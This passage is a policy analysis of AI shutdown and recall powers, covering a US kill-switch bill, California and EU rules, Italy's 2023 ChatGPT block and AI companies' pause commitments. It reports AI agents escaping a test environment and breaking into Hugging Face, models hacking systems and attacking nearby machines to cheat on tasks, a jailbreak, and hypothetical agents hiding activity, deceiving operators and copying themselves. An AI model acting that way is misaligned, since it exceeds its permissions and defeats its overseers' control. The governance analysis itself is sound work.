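Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two events, the June dispute over Anthropic's models and an incident at OpenAI. On July 21, two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Under the bill's definitions, it is doubtful that either event would have allowed an order.

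The testing exclusion is the main obstacle in the OpenAI case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others. CISA could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which agents inside another company's network have left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its test was still running.

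The timing probably explains the poor fit. The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The exclusion stayed in the version Lieu introduced, and it has mattered more since. Anthropic and Meta have also had models hack other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), and Lieu cites such hacks as his reason for urgency. Some exclusion makes sense, because companies would test less thoroughly if every bad result could lead to a shutdown, but it could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test.

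The June dispute does not match the bill's four kinds of incident any better. Officials feared that people would misuse Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards. Nobody reported that the model had resisted shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused deaths or large losses. The government could have argued loss of control, because a jailbroken model acts against its developer's instructions, but such a model is pursuing its user's goal, and Amazon's demonstration would probably count as testing. Lieu's office says the bill would deal with models that have "insufficient guardrails", but weak safeguards are not among the four kinds of incident.

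The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export-control powers in place. If officials received another warning like Amazon's, they could send another letter like Lutnick's without having to show that an incident had occurred, so the new law would apply only when the government chose to use it.

### Objections and replies

Some of the objections to the June order also apply to the bill. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, supports a law with defined thresholds, written notice, deadlines, an appeal and a chance for the company to fix the problem before it loses its product. H.R. 9917 has an appeal and some deadlines, but the company can respond only after the order is issued. Maldonado proposes a procedure adapted from software security, in which the government would confidentially tell the company about a flaw, give it a set time to repair the flaw, and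 take stronger action only if the repair fails.

That procedure would have suited the June jailbreak. It would be dangerous if an agent were already moving through other companies' networks, because the agent would keep doing damage during the repair period. A better bill might require an immediate halt when harm is in progress and allow a repair period when nobody has yet exploited the weakness.

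Maldonado also wants the government to show, before it restricts an American model, that people cannot get the same ability from open-weight or foreign systems. Otherwise, users may switch to models that no US authority can patch or turn off. This is a strong objection to an order like the one in June, which concerned what users could extract from a model. It is weaker against H.R. 9917, whose list mostly concerns how a system itself behaves, because a model that sabotages its own shutdown is dangerous whether or not a rival model could write the same code.

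Lieu accepts that the bill as written doesn't affect open-weight models, which he calls a difficult problem because people can download and change them. He has not ruled out including them in an alert system later.

The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Lieu replies that the bill would not slow model development and compares it to crash testing for cars. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't.

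Maldonado expects the opposite effect on customers. After June, she argues, careful buyers will split their work between suppliers and hesitate to use American models in critical operations. Both predictions could be right, because they concern different powers. A hospital may want its supplier to be able to stop a faulty system and still worry that a minister in another country could order the supplier to stop it. Foreign governments already worry about this. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch". Publishing a list of grounds for an order might reassure allies, but only if the US government stopped using powers that have no such list.

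### Whether an order would work

A lawful shutdown order still has to reach someone who can carry it out. Colgan and colleagues describe six responses to an AI agent that has escaped control. The last, cutting off its electricity, is the least precise and most costly. The last column of the table compares these responses with the powers in H.R. 9917.

| Response | Who carries it out | Why it might fail | Could the bill compel it? |
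|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the agent | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Only from a covered company |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about | Only from a covered company |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control | Yes, where the developer has control |
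| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Only if the operator is itself covered |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many firms must act, and one missed connection is a problem | No, unless they are themselves covered |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad | No |

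Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that runs a retrained model on rented machines and whose agent breaks into a few hundred organisations. The firm falls almost entirely outside the bill because it would probably earn too little from the system to meet the revenue test. The developer might meet the test but has no control over the agent, and the owner of the building is unlikely to count as an AI company. The Secretary therefore could not order anyone who is able to stop the agent.

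Finding the agent might be difficult too. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are more numerous, smaller and less visible. A capable agent could send its operators false records or persuade them that nothing was wrong. If it could copy itself to new machines faster than officials could find it, cutting the power at one site would achieve little. Colgan and colleagues conclude that when companies refuse to act, the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown. They criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

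Feldgoise and colleagues add that different incidents need different shutdown measures. A company can deal with a malicious customer by blocking an account or a network address. If an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, several firms may need to impose broader cutoffs together. Before issuing an order, an official would need to know where the incident started and which measure would end it with the least disruption. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, according to Perez. During that time, the Secretary could not have identified which company should receive an order.

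Perez's study of AI incidents suggests that, for agents, the bill's duty to maintain a working switch could prevent more harm than the Secretary's power to order its use. Perez examined cases where somebody could have stopped a system but nobody did, and asked what was missing. People mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving AI agents or physical harm, and the legal or institutional authority in cases of informational, economic or societal harm. These findings are rough, because two language models classified the incidents and judging what could have happened involves guesswork. Perez would extend the duty to maintain a switch to every point where someone can halt an agent. He would also add emergency authority, absent from H.R. 9917, over the infrastructure that agents run on.

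### California's second attempt

California legislators tried to require a shutdown capability two years before Lieu did. An April 2024 version of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. H.R. 9917 would apply much later, once a system was earning money. SB 1047's full-shutdown clause did not itself give any official the power to order a shutdown.

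OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised SB 1047 for containing "technically infeasible requirements", according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. That complaint has some merit for copies running on other people's machines, but little for models that a company runs itself, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 by taking Fable 5 offline within hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. SB 53, the bill that followed, required companies only to disclose information about their ability to shut down a model, not to have that ability, according to the Assembly analysis.

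On September 18, after the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom issued an order that *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials and outside experts to assess several changes to state law, including a mandatory "kill switch" for frontier models. Independent organisations would continually verify that the switch worked. H.R. 9917 requires no such check before an emergency, so a company and CISA might discover that a switch was faulty only when they needed it.

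The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when companies refused to contain a system themselves. This would let companies act first, as Maldonado wants, but an official would still have to decide when a delay counts as refusal.

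Newsom's announcement does not define an emergency. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the full report for its detailed guidance on shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The recommendations have no legal force, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

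A California law could have effects far beyond the state, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to Newsom's executive order, and an order to switch off a model at its source would affect customers everywhere. But Congress could limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would as introduced bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas that include outside audits and incident reporting. A state would depend on both for evidence when using a shutdown power. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would let stricter state laws stand, but that no bill text had followed.

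### Where the federal bills stand

Several other federal proposals overlap with H.R. 9917. Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill S. 5417 and legislation from Representative Thomas Kean as other attempts to require AI kill switches. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a much broader bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. The pause alone would not reverse any deployment. Klaassen and Frazier cite the bill as a sign that lawmakers fear catastrophe.

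None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If he has to reintroduce it, he will be in a stronger position, because House Democrats will control the chamber and have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. The bill would still need the support of the Senate and of a president whose administration has so far relied on export controls and a voluntary framework.

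## European Union law: recall powers split among many authorities

The bills in Congress would give one official the power to order a shutdown. The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides that power among companies, national regulators and the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act has separate rules for AI systems (finished products) and for the general-purpose models that many of them run on. National regulators supervise most systems, and the Commission supervises the models through its AI Office.

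### One dangerous system, step by step

A hypothetical firm in Lyon sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The software runs on an American developer's general-purpose model, and an ambulance service in Spain uses it. The software starts giving low priority to callers who describe stroke symptoms. The Act classifies the ranking of emergency calls as a "high-risk" use, which is subject to its strictest rules for AI systems. Many of those rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but we will assume for now that they all do.

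A dispatcher could act first. Article 14 requires the Lyon firm, as the system's provider, to build in a "stop" button or something similar that halts the software in a safe state. The ambulance service chooses the people who oversee the system and may press the button. The Act does not define a safe state, but here it would presumably mean that dispatchers rank calls themselves again, which works only if they still know how. Perez points out that no public authority can order anyone to press the button.

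Under Article 26(5), the ambulance service, as the deployer, must suspend its use of the software if it has reason to think that the software may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider and the national regulator without undue delay. The suspension covers only that service, so other customers can keep using the software until somebody else acts. The service also can't inspect the model, and it is supposed to monitor the software against instructions that the provider wrote.

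The Lyon firm can stop the software for everybody. Under Article 20, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system it has reason to believe breaks the Act. It must also report serious incidents to the regulator, within 15 days in most cases, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. But if a Spanish contractor sells the software under its own name, the legal role of provider passes to the contractor, even though the Lyon firm may still be the only one able to switch the software off.

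The next authority is the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. If it finds under Article 79 that the software breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall the software within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the software. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use, so this power covers the software running on the ambulance service's screens.

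The authority's order covers only its own country at first. If the problem extends beyond that country's borders, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, according to the European Commission's online summary *Article 79*. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans. Once the order counts as justified, every member state must also restrict the system.

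Software can also meet every requirement and still misjudge strokes. In that case, Article 82 says the authority must require "all appropriate measures" to remove the danger, but it does not mention recall, and other countries do not have to impose the same measures. Article 83, which covers missing paperwork and safety labels, does mention recall, so the Act is more explicit about recalling a system for those faults than about recalling one that follows the rules but harms people.

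Suppose, finally, that investigators trace the fault to the American model. The Spanish authority has no power over it, but the Commission does. Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no level of danger at which the Commission must use this power, so the Commission can use its own judgment. Withdrawing the model would also disable every other European product that depends on it, including those that work well, so the Commission would have good reason to try everything else first.

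### What is in force

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this, citing late technical standards and governments that had been slow to set up their regulators. It delayed companies' duties but not the powers of public authorities.

| Power | Holder | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button (Article 14) | Deployer's overseer | None | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
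| Suspending use (Article 26) | Deployer | "Without undue delay" | Same dates |
| Correcting, disabling or recalling a system (Article 20) | Provider | "Immediately" | Same dates |
| Ordering a system's withdrawal or recall (Articles 79, 82 and 83) | National authority | Under Article 79, the company gets at most 15 working days to act first | August 2026 |
| Withdrawing or recalling a model (Article 93) | Commission | None fixed | August 2026 |

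High-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service could therefore use software bought in 2026 for four years without the required stop button, and a private company could use an unchanged system indefinitely.

The delay also weakens the national authorities, even though their own powers are in force. Article 79 requires a breach of the Act, and most of the rules that a high-risk system could breach do not apply yet. The part of the Act that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply yet either, so Article 82 does not seem to cover any system for now.

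One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, extends the risk procedure to banned systems and to dangerous ones that break the transparency rules (reproduced on the legal site Springlex, 2024). Since December 2, 2026, the bans have covered systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also cover systems built for other purposes if such images are foreseeable and the maker has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. This ban may be the most likely ground for an early withdrawal.

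The same amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor, under the Act, of most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It has a national authority's powers over these systems, including withdrawal and recall, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

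If the American developer had written the emergency-call software itself, the Spanish authority could only have sent the AI Office a reasoned request to look into it. The AI Office would then have had up to four months to say whether it would act, and the software could have kept misjudging strokes during that time.

### A promise to withdraw unacceptable models

The Commission can also rely on what developers promised by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's rules on models. The Code was published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, and Meta refused.

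Under the Code's Measure 4.2, a signatory that does not find a model's systemic risks acceptable must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. These risks include people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model because it resists changes to its goals or copies itself.

The company decides whether this apparent pre-committed trigger has been met. The Code is still firmer than a company's own safety framework, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when setting fines. Commission officials can also demand documents and test a model, so a company that called an obviously dangerous model acceptable would have to defend that judgment to a regulator.

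### Whether anyone has used these powers

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission or a national authority had ordered a withdrawal or recall under the Act, but the Commission had started using its investigative powers. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

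The Commission sharpened its language in September, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Commission's response to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies in November.

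Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the European market, but the break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model, which the Commission could hardly withdraw. Withdrawing OpenAI's public models would punish the company without stopping the model that caused the break-in.

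Officials may also lack the people and information to act quickly. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the Union had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. It also reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025.

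Some national authorities have begun work. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that Denmark's digital agency had finished its first checks for banned AI practices. But nobody yet knows how long a recall would take. None of this proves that the Act has failed, since its public powers were four months old and recalls should be rare.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT in 2023

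The best European example of a forced stop predates the AI Act. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users other people's conversation titles and some of their payment details.

The Garante also said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models and had not told people about the collection. It added that ChatGPT gave out false information about real people and that OpenAI did not check whether its users were children.

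The order concerned data, but ChatGPT cannot answer users without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. As with Anthropic's models in June 2026, officials used a law written for another purpose, and the company cut off access itself. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI could limit the block to one country.

European data protection law lets a national authority ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main European office normally takes the lead. OpenAI had no office in the Union at the time, so it had no lead authority, and the Garante could act on its own. Regulators elsewhere in Europe asked questions or opened inquiries, but none blocked the service.

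OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it would do, and it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. On April 11, the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, let them correct or delete false information, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until September to introduce a proper age-check system. OpenAI met the first conditions and restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, four weeks after the block.

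The Garante published these conditions for lifting its block, whereas the US government published none in June 2026. OpenAI knew what it had to do and by when, and outsiders could check whether it had done it. The conditions did not remove every problem that had led to the block. ChatGPT still made up facts about people after April 28, although those people now had a way to complain. The Garante accepted better procedures and a schedule for the rest, which seems reasonable for privacy violations that a company can reduce step by step. Such a list would be harder to write for a model that had deceived its developers, because perhaps nobody would know which repair would be enough.

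Other regulators had much the same evidence as the Garante but let ChatGPT run while they investigated. If they were right to do so, the block was a false alarm. But the Garante got changes from OpenAI within a month, and an inquiry alone probably would not have worked as fast.

### The EU among forty instruments

The EU's rules may be slow and divided, but only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement to stop, and the EU AI Act is one of them. The rest are a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop the AI system itself while it is running. The other four suspend a service or end somebody's right to use it. California's law, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours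 of discovering that the customer has disabled the required labelling.

The survey counts laws that legislators have passed, including some that do not apply yet. The EU is among the three because of its stop-button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend, both of which are now delayed.

| | Who can order a stop | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| EU | National authorities, the AI Office and the Commission | For systems, usually a breach and a chance for the company to fix it; for models, the Commission's judgment |
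| Korea | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to someone's life or body |
| Vietnam | The state agencies in charge of AI | A serious incident |
| China | Several government departments | A breach that the company refuses to correct, or serious circumstances |

Korea's emergency shutdown power has the clearest trigger of the four. A company that receives a request must comply unless it has good cause not to, and the government does not have to prove a breach first. But the law gives the power to every central agency without making any of them responsible for using it, and Perez doubts the power could work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

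Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides duties most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the state, while the organisations using it must record the incident and help. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall, whether or not the company has already acted.

Vietnam also handles older systems better than the EU. It gives systems already in use 12 to 18 months to comply, but during that time its authorities can suspend any they judge likely to cause serious harm. The EU exempts older high-risk systems from its new duties without giving its authorities a comparable power under the Act.

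China's rules mostly concern what AI services say to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. Rules for human-like chatbots that took effect in July 2026 go further, requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Fines under these rules reach only 200,000 yuan, even when people have been hurt, so the threat of closure probably matters more to a large company than the fine.

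### Backup or waiting

Supporters of divided power can argue that each holder sees different evidence. In the imagined case, dispatchers would notice the misjudged calls, the Lyon firm could compare records from all its customers, and the Commission could test the underlying model. If one were careless or under political pressure, another could still act. Italy's block of ChatGPT supports this argument, since most national data protection regulators left it running and a single European regulator might well have done the same.

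A single authority would have its own problems. Perez notes that it would have to keep in contact with every firm that controls part of a system, decide the order in which they act, and check that each had done so. It would also be a single target for lobbying.

The objection is that each holder may assume that another will act, a problem that economists have modelled. The AI Act gives them grounds for that assumption. A national authority normally acts only after the company has had time to do so, and when the AI Office has sole charge of a system, the national authority can do little under the Act except make requests. Perez describes the holders as linked by a chain of notifications, in which nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A deployer that has suspended its own use and sent the required notices has met its legal duty, even if the software is still running in many other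 places.

The objection seems stronger for the AI Act as written. Dividing recall power among several authorities provides backup only if each can act without the others, and the Act mostly requires them to act in sequence. The best-known AI systems it covers have the least backup, because the July amendments left the AI Office as their only public supervisor under the Act. That choice was reasonable, since 27 national authorities could give one company 27 different orders. But the Garante could move quickly in 2023 partly because no other authority was in charge.

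In urgent cases, European data protection law lets a national authority that is not the lead authority impose measures in its own country for up to three months. A similar rule in the AI Act would let a national authority suspend a dangerous system while the AI Office took its four months to decide what to do. The suspension would end on a fixed date, which would limit the damage from a false alarm.

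## AI companies' promises to pause their own models

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer promises to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but the developer decides whether they are. The largest AI companies had already made similar promises voluntarily, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous abilities that a future model might have and explains how the company will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on these documents.

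### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it could complete half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

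Each level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet those requirements. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, through either more computing power or better methods.

Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin in effective compute so that the model could not cross it between tests. If a test gave that warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. This was close to a pre-committed trigger for a pause. Training could resume once Anthropic had put the safeguards in place, or had shown that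 the test was too cautious and replaced it.

Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said that the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

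### Eight revisions

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. The table lists the main changes, based on the changelog and current wording in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Training stops if the safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | The promise stays, but Anthropic argues that a model is far from dangerous instead of relying on tests fixed in advance |
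| 2.1, March 2025 | "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" | Anthropic may build a model at one safety level before it has tests for the next |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | The strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | Anthropic may pause in any situation but usually does not have to |
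| 3.4, July 2026 | "intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" | AI that speeds up research does not count if overall progress stays level |

The promise to pause remained through the first revisions, but its trigger became less precise. In 2024 Anthropic allowed six months of improvements between full assessments, up from three, and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk acceptable.

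In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, according to Semafor, and replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Its policy now separates the steps it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it believes the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low.

Anthropic's plans for itself differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. At the threshold where AI can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical work on its models and have an outside expert review its published account of the risks. It recommends that developers in the industry make a strong argument that nobody, including a powerful state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will advocate that standard but cannot guarantee that it will meet it alone.

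Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. They must explain their reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

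### Delay that depends on rivals

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They cover two situations and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but the commitment ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but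 not necessarily a delay.

Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, although this is probably the most dangerous case and may also be the most likely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With a gap that small, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody was about to catch up. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

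In its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed this policy in April 2025 and would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI's clause sets a limit that a rival's conduct can loosen, while Anthropic's imposes no duty to delay unless its rivals' conduct triggers one. OpenAI's condition is easier for outsiders to check, because a rival's releases are public and its unreleased models and internal safeguards mostly are not. But OpenAI's clause could let one careless release lower the standard for everyone. If several companies had such a clause, each could cite the others' conduct as a reason to loosen its own limit.

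Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model needs stronger protections. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of these protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators.

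### OpenAI pauses some of its work on Astra

OpenAI held back work in the summer of 2026, partly because agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks, which OpenAI used to make its research systems more secure and to monitor more of them.

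The other reason was Astra, an upcoming model that had not taken part in the break-in. On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

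OpenAI paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI had set this trigger in advance, and it acted while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. Waiting for certainty would have made the company more likely to miss a point when it should have paused.

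On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and described the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so the company built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took over the computer when the browser opened a file.

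OpenAI kept training on a smaller scale and allowed Astra projects that met the new rules, giving safety research priority in the move to more secure systems. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, restarting it after new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments remained on hold.

OpenAI made all of these decisions itself, including that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To see whether the models would cheat, OpenAI also gave them very hard tasks and left nearby systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and a much more capable model can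 do better than an older one and still not be safe enough.

OpenAI also adopted a rule that is close to an automatic trigger. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects employees to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Employees are therefore expected to pause even if they are unsure, whereas under most of the laws and policies described so far, an official or executive has to find grounds for a stop.

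OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the slowdown as a matter of judgment rather than rules. He said the company had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by then. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

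### Anthropic meets a threshold and delays a model

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had crossed its own threshold for automated AI research. Companies cross this threshold if their models can replace all of their researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if they "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the difference and further acceleration likely.

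Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy shortly before its stock market listing. Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic can cross the policy's threshold on a forecast, before the rate of progress has doubled. The policy defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the earlier rate would have produced in two. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to its research. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the threshold, and the policy lets it redact sensitive details from the public version of a Risk Report.

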